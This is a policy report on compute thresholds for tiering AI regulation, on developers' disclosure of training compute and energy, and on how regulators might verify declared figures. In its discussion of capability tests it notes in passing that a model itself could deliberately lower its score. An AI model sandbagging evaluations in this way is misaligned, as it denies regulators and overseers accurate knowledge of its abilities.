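| Jurisdiction and measure | Trigger | Compute reported | Hardware reported | Energy reported | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for biological models; large clusters | Cluster speed, but no set item for a model's total | Existence and location of clusters | No | Federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
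| US, draft Commerce rule | Training runs and clusters above set thresholds | Notice of covered runs | Notice of covered clusters | No | Bureau of Industry and Security | Never finalised |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | No | No | No | Mainly the public | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | No | No | No | Public and state | Starts 1 January 2027 |
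| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOPs and further criteria | No separate duty | No | No | Ministry of Science and ICT | In force |
| California, AB 222, May 2025 version | 10^25 operations | No | No | MWh to develop and operate each model | Public | Model duties removed July 2025; bill held August 2025 |
| US, AI Environmental Impacts Act, 2024 | Voluntary | No | No | Guidelines covering a model's whole life | NIST, then mostly public | Lapsed |
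| US, AI Environmental Impacts Act, 2026 | AI data centre above 50 MW | No | No chip count | Facility energy, PUE, carbon per task | EPA, then mostly public | In committee |
| US, S. 4213 | Data centre of at least 25 MW | No | No chip count | Data-centre energy | State | Bill |
| California, AB 1577 | Data centre of at least 10 MW | No | Electrical capacity of computing equipment | Monthly facility energy and PUE | Energy Commission; public sees aggregates | Signed September 2026 |

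## Is training compute a sound basis for sorting models into tiers?

Lawmakers in the EU, California, New York and South Korea have all used total training compute, measured in FLOP, to identify the models that need special rules. This approach treats compute as a proxy for a model's abilities and those abilities as a proxy for the harm it could do, and critics dispute both links.

### The case for compute

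Heim and Koessler base their defence on scaling laws, regularities that researchers found by training many models of different sizes. A model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts the next token. If the model gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, the loss for that token is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. At one in four, it is about 1.4. The average loss over a large body of text falls fairly predictably as training compute rises. Erben and colleagues show this pattern across 231 language models.

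Models with lower loss usually do better on tests of mathematics, coding or general knowledge. But progress on a single task can come in jumps, and larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks. Erben and colleagues find that compute correlates weakly with average results over many tasks and doesn't reliably predict results on any one of them. This is a problem for a regulator concerned with one ability, such as breaking into computer systems.

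Epoch AI tested how closely training compute tracks capability by taking models whose compute was known and estimating it from their test scores alone. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25, which wrongly put it above the EU's upper threshold. The method uses only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, and Epoch AI doesn't apply it to reasoning models. So among ordinary language models of similar efficiency, compute separates a 10^24 FLOP model from a 10^26 FLOP one quite well, but it is little help in telling which of two models near the threshold is more capable.

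The other advantages are practical. Companies budget for large runs in advance, so a regulator can ask for security measures before there is a finished model to steal. Calculating training compute takes little effort. Cloud companies' records offer an outside check, although a much less useful one when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. Heim and Koessler also think compute is hard to game, because a developer that cuts it without changing its methods gets a weaker model. The heavier duties also fall on companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOPs and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic prices.

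They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and want the threshold to serve as a first filter for choosing which models deserve a closer look. Developers above it would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine which safeguards they had to keep. A rough measure that is cheap to obtain can justify fairly light duties, but expensive duties need better evidence. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological assessment. Under this approach, most AI rules, including those on discrimination, copyright and privacy, would not depend on compute.

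The AI Act only partly fits this idea. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold has to mitigate risks and secure the model before any test has shown a need. Heim and Koessler accept such precautions as long as the developer can later drop the unnecessary ones, and they interpret the right to contest upper-tier classification as a way to do this.

### Objections and replies

Bommasani objected in November 2023 that compute measures the resources used to train a model but not how the developer distributes it. Two models trained with the same amount of compute have very different effects if one stays in a laboratory and the other runs inside hundreds of products. He wrote that nobody had shown that compute predicts the results of risk tests, let alone effects on society.

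Heim and Koessler reply that effects on society appear only after release, the same point Google made about user numbers. That is a good answer for duties on security and testing, but it is much less convincing for harms that grow with use, such as biased answers, because the number of people affected is the better guide there and a delay of some months does less damage.

In July 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of the research group Cohere For AI, criticised compute thresholds more broadly in her essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the essay for policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it has a stake in the rules, but the argument can be checked. Hooker argues that better data, better training methods and new model designs all raise ability without extra compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores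 to train a network that recognised cats in images, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

Cohere adds that Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. The gap in training compute is only about fivefold, because Meta trained Llama-3 8B on a great deal of text. Llama-3 8B took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOPs. Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion tokens, so the architecture formula gives 3.8 × 10^24. The example still supports Cohere, since the model trained with less compute performed better, but Llama-3 8B was also seven months newer and had better data and methods. Within the Llama 3 family, which shares most of its data and methods, the larger runs produced the better models. The example mostly shows that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated, and is much weaker evidence that compute is uninformative about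 models of the same date.

Cohere also objects that even a perfect measure of ability would miss much of the risk. A model that summarises hospital patients' notes can do more damage than the same model searching a historical archive. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it powers a refrigerator or runs through a dangling live wire. Heim and Koessler would leave such risks to rules on particular uses, like the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those rules would cover the hospital model, but they deal less well with toxic or sensitive training data, which affects the model wherever anyone uses it.

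Heim and Koessler say that Hooker overlooks the purpose of thresholds, which is to act as a first filter rather than a final judgment of risk. This defence covers only harmless models that fall above the threshold, which testing can clear at limited cost. A dangerous model below the threshold doesn't have to be tested, so no later stage corrects the mistake. The AI Act lets the Commission move a model into the upper tier, but officials first need some reason to look at it.

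### Can one line cover text, images and biology?

Bommasani also argued that a single compute threshold cannot suit every kind of model. A threshold high enough to single out leading language models misses image generators, some of which people had already used to make pornography. Lowering it to include them would also cover many ordinary language models.

Later evidence supports him. Epoch AI's mid-2025 review found no image, audio or biology models it believed exceeded the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, although it included three video models, Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3, on speculative grounds. Stable Diffusion 3, a well-known image generator, reportedly took less than 10^23 FLOPs to train, under a hundredth of that threshold.

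One option is to set a separate compute threshold for each field, as the revoked US order did for biology. Heim and Koessler are unsure that this works. Specialised biological tools, such as those that predict the shape of proteins, take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to be useful would cover many laboratories. Data quality also matters more for these tools, and there is little research on their scaling laws. Cohere points out that the US order applied its lower threshold to models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a developer could have avoided it by mixing in enough non-biological text.

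Heim and Koessler's framework implies that image models need rules on pornography and similar harms that apply regardless of training compute. This position is coherent, but it limits compute tiers to language models and their close relatives.

### Cheap training, distillation and reasoning

The correlation between compute and ability has looked weaker since 2024. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. If a fifth of the training compute for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came after this stage, R1 took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOPs in total. Erben and colleagues cite both models as examples of rising efficiency, and both are well below the EU's upper threshold. Epoch AI's list of models above that threshold includes weaker ones, such as Inflection-2 from 2023.

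Among top models, using the most compute doesn't guarantee the best performance. Epoch AI lists the training run for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Grok 4 gets 147.4 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score. OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier, gets 146.8, and GPT-5, released a month later, gets 150.0. OpenAI has not published the compute for either model, so the comparison can't show whether they needed less, or how much less. The scores would count against using FLOPs to rank models within the upper tier, but not against using a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs as a filter, since all three models are probably above it.

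Distillation is a harder case, because a student model can take little compute to train and still inherit much of its teacher's ability. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's small reasoning models, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, are probably below 10^25 FLOP, although OpenAI has not explained how it made them. A defender of thresholds can answer that a teacher above the threshold has already been tested, so the regulator knows what to expect from the student. Erben and colleagues take roughly this view of any ability that spreads to cheaper models, and would try other regulatory tools before lowering the threshold. But a different company may train the student, and the teacher's safeguards don't automatically carry over.

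In 2023, Bommasani cited reinforcement learning as an example of a method that greatly changes a model's behaviour with little compute. Erben and colleagues describe a related method, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For Tülu 405B, an open model, this stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs, roughly 1/80,000 of the 4 × 10^25 used in the original training, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

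Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% of the pre-training compute and at most 14% in the large cases they knew of. That advice is now outdated. DeepSeek-R1 probably exceeded the 14% maximum within six months, and the main reinforcement learning run for Reflection's Beam took more than twice the chip time of its pre-training. This shift makes compute a more useful measure, provided that the law counts reinforcement learning, as the EU's cumulative definition mostly does. Erben and colleagues feared that developers would keep improving old models by methods that used too little compute to show up in the total, but weeks of reinforcement learning on thousands of chips would show up. However, regulators lack a scaling law for the combined total that is as well established as the one for pre-training.

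Training compute does not include the computation a model uses when it answers, often called test-time compute. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOPs for each token it generates, so a direct answer of 500 tokens takes 5 × 10^13 FLOPs. If the model first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the same answer takes about forty times as much computation and may be far better, but the model's tier does not change. Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from their test scores for this reason. The ability to reason at length depends on earlier training, so training compute still captures part of it. Measuring the rest requires testing the finished model at its highest reasoning setting.

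### The number of models above the thresholds

In its July 2024 critique, Cohere complained that few models reached the thresholds. The more pressing worry now is that too many do. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOPs, and 22 more that it could not rule out. It puts two of the 33 above 10^26, Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The list stops around the middle of 2025, too early to include Grok 4, and counts variants of one model together, so the counts of 33 and two are minimums for late 2026.

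The compute estimates are also rough. Epoch AI rates nine of its 33 entries as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. Six have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25, so with the 30% margin in the Commission's guidelines, they could fall on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects the number above 10^26 from trends in investment, chip prices and the number of models released:

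| Scenario | Largest training cluster in 2030 | Models above 10^26 FLOPs, start of 2027 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 |

These projections date from May 2025 and cover only notable models that involve a new training run. For the EU's lower figure of 10^25, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Erben and colleagues' projections for 10^25, at three dates up to August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007 models, which is too wide to be much help in planning a regulator's staffing.

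The AI Office could manage a few hundred notifications a year but not a few hundred thorough model evaluations, and attempting them would leave it less time for the few most advanced models. The growing number of models above the threshold is therefore a stronger argument against attaching heavy duties to a fixed 10^25 FLOP threshold than against using it to collect information.

### Which way should the threshold move?

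The AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary so that it reflects the state of the art. Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. It has to fall as training becomes more efficient if it is meant to keep covering models of a given ability, but rise with the largest training runs if it is meant to single out the most advanced models.

A compute threshold that tracks a given ability would soon fall far below one that tracks the largest training runs. Suppose the compute needed for that ability falls to a third each year, while the largest runs grow 4.5 times. If both thresholds started at 10^25 in December 2023, three years later the first would be 3.7 × 10^23 and the second 9.1 × 10^26, about 2,500 times higher. The lower threshold would also cover many start-ups and academic groups.

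Heim and Koessler think the Act follows the second aim, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. They add that the threshold could rise for reasons unrelated to efficiency, such as if testing showed that models above it posed little danger, or if society learned to defend itself against a given capability. They also doubt that "increased hardware efficiency", which the Act cites, is a good reason to change the threshold, because cheaper chips let more companies reach 10^25 FLOPs but don't make a model trained with that amount more dangerous.

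Erben and colleagues, in their study for the JRC, recommend raising the upper threshold to 10^26 and using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Heim is an author of both papers, so they are not independent endorsements of compute, and the study does not speak for the Commission, which has kept 10^25. It considers three ways to keep the line current:

- A dynamic threshold would follow the largest known run automatically, for example at a tenth of its compute. With Grok 4 as the largest, it would stand at 5 × 10^25.
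- Regular reviews would take place on fixed dates, in consultation with industry and technical experts.
- Ongoing assessment would let a permanent expert body change the threshold whenever the evidence called for it.

An automatic rule is simple, but it gives companies a reason to time or slant their announcements, because one published figure can change the threshold for every rival. It also depends on developers publishing their compute totals. Fixed reviews are predictable but may be too slow. The study's summary recommends two reviews a year, while its main text leans towards ongoing assessment, and the two could be combined. At the growth rates cited in the study, the compute used in the largest training runs doubles roughly every six months, so each review would have to set a threshold that still made sense by the next one. The study suggests that the regulator publish the range it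 expects for future thresholds, since a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know which rules will apply when it ends.

The recommended threshold of 10^26 shows why updating matters more than the starting point. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had only two models above it, far fewer than the study's target of 10 to 20. Epoch AI's median projection for the start of 2027 is about 30, so the threshold would go from too narrow to too broad in around eighteen months.

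### Users, tests, revenue and mixed criteria

Every alternative gives up something that compute provides:

| Measure | When it is known | How well outsiders can check it | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training, as an estimate | Fairly well, with a cloud company's help | Distillation, or moving work into categories that don't count |
| Users | After release | Well for a developer's own service, poorly for open models | Selling through other firms |
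| Dependent applications | After release | Well only if other firms must declare them | Merging several applications into one |
| Capability tests | During and after training | With access to the model and expert staff | Choosing easy tests, or scoring low on purpose |
| Developer's revenue | Before training | Well, from audited accounts | Training in a separate company |

Bommasani prefers measures of impact, as in the Digital Services Act's tier for very large platforms. He concedes that the comparison with platforms is imperfect, because most people use foundation models through other companies' products. Counting those products gives a trivial app the same weight as an important one. Adding up their users has a similar problem. Duolingo and the bank Morgan Stanley both built on GPT-4, for example, and a user total would count a language learner the same as a bank client. He also proposed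 a grace period for developers whose models suddenly become popular. The Stanford proposal later turned these ideas into its seven possible measures.

Heim and Koessler accept that user numbers track the risk of accidents and some kinds of misuse. But user numbers do not track the risk of theft, or of a model behaving dangerously before release. User numbers are therefore the better basis for a law mainly concerned with wide social effects, while compute is the better basis for one mainly concerned with catastrophic misuse.

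Capability tests come closer to measuring risk than either. Bommasani found them promising but immature in 2023, and Heim and Koessler listed specific defects in 2024. A small change in the wording of a question can change the result, a failed test does not prove that an ability is absent, and a company or even the model itself can deliberately lower the score. Indexes like Epoch AI's have since made overall scores easier to compare. That helps Cohere's proposal for a moving threshold, under which a model would face more scrutiny if it scored in the top percentiles for its type. But some models would always face more scrutiny under this rule, even if all models were safe, and a developer couldn't know its model's tier until training was finished. A general ability score is also a poor substitute for a test of a specific risk, such as knowledge useful for making weapons.

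"Effective compute" is an attempt to combine the two approaches. It adjusts a FLOP total for progress in methods by estimating how much compute an older method would have needed to reach the same performance. Heim and Koessler find it promising but advise regulators not to use it yet. The result depends on which performance test is used, and checking it would require companies to disclose more confidential information.

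Bommasani rejects the developer's size as a criterion. Some of the most influential models came from start-ups such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while a large company may train a model for a narrow part of its business. Revenue works better as an additional condition, which is how California and New York use it. Total spending on a model would include the data and staff costs that a FLOP figure misses, but companies would have to divide shared costs between projects, and accountants could divide them very differently.

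Combining compute with other criteria can fix some of these faults, depending on how the law combines them. If the law requires both conditions, as California does with compute and revenue for its heavier tier, it covers fewer harmless models but misses more dangerous ones. If either condition is enough, the reverse happens. Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with capability tests to cover the most capable models, or with user numbers to cover the most widely used. Bommasani also sees potential in combined criteria.

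Annex XIII of the AI Act, which guides the Commission when it moves a model into the upper tier, is a mixture of this second kind. It lists the number of parameters, the quality and size of the dataset, training compute, the types of input and output, test results and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. This list could catch an efficient model that a compute threshold would miss, which answers the most serious objection to the first filter. But Annex XIII gives the Commission factors to weigh and no formula, so a developer can't be sure of the result in advance. The number of registered users is also a poor measure of an open model's reach, because anyone can download the model without registering.

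### Reporting compute without using it for tiers

Most of these objections concern the threshold and are not reasons to keep training compute secret or unrecorded. If compute is a misleading guide to risk, people need the figures to show that. Without published totals, lawmakers who want to know which companies a tier would cover have to rely on outsiders' guesses. Epoch AI's list of 33 models cites a developer-announced total for only one, Inflection-2. In its wider database, Epoch AI treats figures labelled "speculative" as accurate only to within a factor of 30, so a model with that label listed at 10^25 FLOPs could have used between 3.3 × 10^23 and 3 × 10^26.

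Reports from below the threshold are especially useful. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. The developer of such a model may have under-reported its compute or found a much more efficient method. A more efficient method would be early evidence that the threshold needed to change. Regulators can't make this comparison for models below the threshold if the law collects FLOP totals only from those above it.

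Using training compute to set tiers also makes the reported figure less trustworthy. A developer at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOPs has a strong reason to choose an estimate of 9.9 × 10^24 if the lower figure spares it from having to assess systemic risks. If tiers depended on the number of users or on test results, that reason would mostly disappear, and developers might report compute more honestly. Basing tiers on something else would therefore be a reason to keep compute on the reporting form.

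## What do developers disclose in practice, and can it be checked?

Most large AI companies publish little about the resources they use to train their models. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a team led from Stanford has run since 2023, scores companies on what they make public. In its latest edition, from December 2025, only two of the 13 companies, IBM and Writer, had disclosed the compute and energy used in a final training run. Neither makes the largest models, and the companies that probably use the most compute disclosed the least about it.

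### How the Index scores companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how they build, test and distribute their main models. Companies could submit a report on each indicator, and the researchers compiled reports from public documents for those that did not. Two researchers then scored every indicator independently. They agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies saw their draft scores and could correct them or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

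| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Company reports |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven company reports, six compiled by the researchers |

The fall from 58 to 41 exaggerates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, left only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored a different set of companies. But companies did become less cooperative. According to the website of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 74% of those contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

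In 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed 6.0 × 10^23 FLOPs, 570,000 to 760,000 kWh and 2 to 300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, but in 2025 it disclosed none of the three for its newer model. The 2024 emissions range was too wide to be of much use. Even on France's low-carbon grid, 570,000 kWh would cause about 13 tonnes of emissions, so the 2-tonne figure probably includes credit for purchases of clean power.

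### Results for compute, hardware, energy and emissions

Nine of the 2025 indicators concern computing resources. The published scores imply these totals:

| Item | Companies with the point, of 13 |
|---|---|
| Who supplied the computing | 9 |
| Training time | 3 or 4 |
| Type and number of chips | 3 or 4 |
| Division of compute between teams | 3 or 4 |
| Emissions | 3 |
| FLOPs in the final run | 2 |
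| FLOPs including research and development | 2 |
| Energy | 2 |
| Water | 2 |

IBM and Writer each earned all nine points, and DeepSeek came third with four. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and the image company Midjourney earned none. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned one, for naming the supplier of their computing. Naming the supplier is easy and reveals little if the company runs its own data centres.

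A developer can also earn a point without publishing a number, if it lacks the information and names the company that has it. The counts in the table are therefore upper limits on how many developers published a number.

Outsiders can sometimes calculate a figure even when the developer earned no point for disclosing it. DeepSeek earned no point for training compute, although it had published the parameter and token counts needed to calculate the total for DeepSeek-V3, the base of its R1 model. Meta earned points only for its computing supplier and its emissions, yet *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that Meta published GPU-hours and the type of hardware for every Llama release. Those disclosures probably earned no points because a GPU-hour total doesn't show how many chips were used or how much calendar time training took.

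For Llama 4, Meta reported 1,999 tonnes of CO2 equivalent by the location-based method and zero by the market-based one. A reader can convert the first figure to energy use only by assuming a carbon intensity. At 0.3 to 0.5 kg per kWh, it corresponds to 4,000 to 6,700 MWh.

### Environmental disclosure since 2010

The Index covers only a few companies, over three years. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation by Omission*, examined all 754 models from 2010 to early 2025 in Epoch AI's list of notable models, and sorted them into three groups:

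- Direct disclosure means that the developer published energy use or emissions, whether measured or estimated.
- Indirect disclosure means that it published the training compute or released the model's weights, so that outsiders could make an estimate.
- No disclosure covers everything else.

From 2010 to 2018, 17% of notable models had indirect disclosure and none had direct disclosure, meaning an energy or emissions figure. Researchers then began to take an interest in AI's environmental impact, and direct disclosure rose to a peak of 10% in 2022. After ChatGPT's release late that year, more developers kept their models and methods private, and by the first quarter of 2025 most new models had neither kind of disclosure.

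Luccioni and colleagues also weighted disclosure by use, using May 2025 traffic figures from OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to models from many companies.

| Disclosure | Models among the 20 most used | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 2% |
| Indirect | 3 (DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Nemo) | 14% |
| None | 16 | 84% |

The 84% covers only one platform and leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps. The models behind those apps are closed, so the share for all AI use is probably higher. The category of indirect disclosure is also generous, since outsiders can use a model's weights to measure the electricity needed to run it but not the electricity used to train it.

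### Documents for models released in 2026

Disclosure for leading closed models had not improved by the end of 2026. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, charts the leading models over time and finds no developer-reported training compute figure for any of them. Almost all the leading models of the past year lack even an outside estimate.

Ritchie thinks companies could publish their totals immediately, because they already have to track them for regulators. A longer article, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler, 2026), argues that outsiders need these figures to judge how soon AI progress might slow, a reason unrelated to tiers or the environment. AI improves partly because developers use more compute and partly because they find better methods. Growth in compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections,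 which take years to build, whereas better methods face no such limits. Without compute figures for the newest models, nobody outside the companies can tell how much each has contributed.

Companies have published other numbers instead. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* included a snapshot of how the company divides its compute between activities. The breakdown helps readers judge the company's priorities, but to calculate the training compute for one model, they would also need the company's total compute and the share that went into that model.

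Energy disclosures have also concentrated on the use of models. Google published its measurements for Gemini prompts, and its cloud business gives customers emissions figures by project, region and service. Amazon's cloud business launched a similar tool in April 2026. Google's tool leaves out the emissions from training, and Amazon's does not break emissions down by token.

Models with public weights usually come with a technical report, so there is more to examine. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 such releases against 24 of the Index's indicators, applied only to pre-training. Only two releases met the full requirement for training compute, and only two met the one for training time. The requirements are strict, and some reports that gave GPU-hours or a compute budget fell short because they did not explain the method well enough or say which stage of training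 the number covered. A reader could still use such a number for a rough estimate.

Developers often disclosed less about newer releases than about their predecessors. Across 24 comparisons within model families, the total score fell 11 times and rose six times. For compute alone, developers gained credit six times and lost it ten times. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 out of 24 for its early models to 5 for V3, 4 for V3.2 and 3 for V4-Flash. Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 5, the same as the first Qwen. Mistral's score rose from 1 to 3. Most of the 24 indicators concern training data, so these totals are only a loose guide to what the companies disclose about compute.

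The Allen Institute's Olmo models are among the best documented, but even their reports can omit a figure that an earlier report disclosed. The Olmo 3 report earned credit for hardware, which the Olmo 2 report had not, but lost the credit Olmo 2's had earned for training compute and for naming the computing supplier. The institute's staff published detailed energy figures for Olmo 3 in a separate paper, so a reader who looked only at the main report would miss them.

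The same thing happens with model cards, the short summaries that developers post alongside a model. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined the cards of 26 models that write software and found that none used the standard emissions field provided by the hosting site Hugging Face, although some of the models' technical papers discussed emissions. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) found the field on only 2,422 of Hugging Face's more than two million model pages. Many of the two million probably hold small or lightly adapted models, so the share of pages that use the field is a poor measure of how much energy use goes unreported.

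### Open and closed models

Developers of open-weight models disclose more on average, but one very transparent company in each group raises that group's average considerably. In the 2025 Index, the five open-weight developers earned 18 of their 45 possible points for computing resources, or 40%, while the eight closed developers earned 12 of 72, or 17%. IBM earned half of the open-weight group's points, and Writer earned three-quarters of the closed group's. Without those two companies, the shares fall to 25% and 5%.

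Releasing a model's weights does not by itself lead to good documentation. Islam and Zaman found that models released only as weights averaged 5.2 points out of 24, while those whose developers also shared the training code and data, or enough information to reproduce them, averaged 16.1. Some of the gap arises because sharing code and data itself earns points. But the law often treats open release as a substitute for documentation, as the EU does below its upper tier, and the scores suggest that releasing the weights is a weak substitute.

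Business model may matter as much as openness. The three highest scorers in 2025, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other companies. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, corporate customers can ask for documentation before they sign a contract. The Index does not test whether this explains their higher scores.

### Has anything changed since August 2025?

There is no sign that the EU's duties have led developers to publish more about compute or energy. This is unsurprising, since the law requires them to keep these figures for the AI Office rather than publish them.

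The best evidence from the first year comes from *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, which includes a review of the documentation for 39 models. On average the models met 97% of the criteria on architecture but only 11.5% of those on compute and energy. Developers had published no information on energy consumption for 33 of the 39. The review covers one point in time, so it cannot show whether these numbers had risen or fallen. Among the releases that Islam and Zaman followed past August 2025, DeepSeek's score fell, Olmo's stayed the same and Mistral's rose.

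Companies that signed the EU's code of practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 Index than those that did not. Most of the difference came from information about how customers may use the models. The researchers gathered most of their material before the duties began, so the difference could not show an effect of the law.

Private disclosure may have grown in the meantime. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a general move towards sharing information privately, in both voluntary commitments and recent laws. This makes outside assessment harder. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents 242 questions for grading the summaries of training data that the EU requires developers to publish. Outsiders cannot grade the compute and energy entries in this way because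 those entries are confidential.

### How outsiders estimate the missing figures

Epoch AI's database is the main source of estimates for undisclosed training compute. Researchers calculate these estimates with the architecture or hardware formula when they know enough of the inputs. Otherwise, they compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is known.

Small uncertainties in each input multiply. Suppose press reports suggest that a company trained a model on 50,000 to 100,000 H100s for 60 to 120 days, at 25% to 50% utilisation. Each range spans only a factor of two, but the resulting compute estimate spans a factor of eight, from 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.1 × 10^26 FLOPs. That estimate is too imprecise to show whether the model was above California's threshold of 10^26. If the company might have trained in 8-bit arithmetic, the upper end would double.

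Epoch AI's roughest estimates of training compute could be off by a factor of 30 in either direction. Even these are accurate enough to show that training compute has grown enormously over the decades, but they are much too rough for comparing two models from the same year.

Developers can expose errors by publishing their own figures later, and for emissions this has happened several times. The best-known case involves the claim that training an AI model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes, which comes from a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and others. The paper estimated carbon emissions of 284 tonnes for an automated search for a better model design. *Misinformation by Omission*, which Strubell co-wrote, blames journalists and others for applying the number to AI training in general, when it described a rare and unusually large procedure. That complaint is fair, but Patterson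 and colleagues also found the estimate itself to be 88 times too high, so the true figure would be about 3.2 tonnes.

The outside estimate for BLOOM was also too high, by a factor of roughly three to four. These cases suggest that secrecy can hurt a company's reputation, an argument Luccioni and colleagues make directly to developers. Two cases are too few to prove that outsiders usually overestimate.

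An estimate can also spread long after people have forgotten its origin. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, to a 2023 remark by Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy. He said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a search, and someone then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for the energy of a search by ten. Hennessy did not work for OpenAI, and he was talking about cost, not energy. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy consumption, 53 repeated the claim. Google later measured 0.24 Wh for a typical Gemini prompt, less than a tenth of the claimed figure, but this was for another company's product two years later, so it cannot show what ChatGPT used in 2023.

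*Hugging Carbon* tested its estimation method more systematically, against 292 models with published emissions. It reports that its estimates broadly matched the disclosed values for a selection of well-known models. It also found that many disclosures contained mistakes or contradicted one another, so a mismatch does not always mean that the estimate was wrong. Any such test, including Epoch AI's comparison of known compute with test scores, can use only models whose developers publish figures, and these may differ from the closed models for which people most need estimates.

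### Checking a declared figure

A regulator is better placed than an outside researcher to check a developer's figures, because it can demand the inputs to a calculation as well as the result. In a study for the JRC, Erben and colleagues describe several options for checking training compute but do not report testing any of them.

The easiest check is to compare independent estimates of training compute. A developer would supply one FLOP total based on its hardware and another based on the model's architecture, and the regulator could add a third based on energy. Suppose a developer reports 10,000 MWh for a data centre with a PUE of 1.25. The computing equipment then used 8,000 MWh, which is about 8.3 million H100-hours at the measured average of 0.96 kW per GPU. At 40% utilisation, that is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOPs. A declared total of 9 × 10^24 would be compatible with this estimate, especially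 if the energy figure included failed runs that the FLOP total left out, but the developer would need to explain a total of 10^24.

Erben and colleagues treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence that a developer has not complied. They note that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. Comparison therefore cannot settle whether a model is above or below a threshold. As with the cross-check on Beam, agreement shows only that the developer's numbers are consistent with each other, and proving them true requires evidence from someone other than the developer.

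Cloud companies can provide some of that evidence, because their billing and performance records show how many chips a customer had, how the chips were connected and for how long. Tens of thousands of chips on a fast shared network for several weeks strongly suggest a large training run. If the records show 20,000 H100s for 60 days, the customer could have performed about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOPs at 40% utilisation. Some of that may have gone into experiments or serving users, so the records give only a rough upper limit on training compute.

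More detailed data on chip activity would narrow the gap. According to the study, collecting it is technically feasible, and the law is the harder problem because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The study suggests a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud company for records to support its declaration.

### Finding runs that nobody declared

Checking declarations does not catch developers that never make one. To find them, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators learn who has enough hardware to train a very large model. Cloud companies could be required to verify the identity of their biggest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Regulators could also map large clusters using company announcements, reports from owners, chip suppliers' sales records and, as a last resort, satellite images or data on electricity use.

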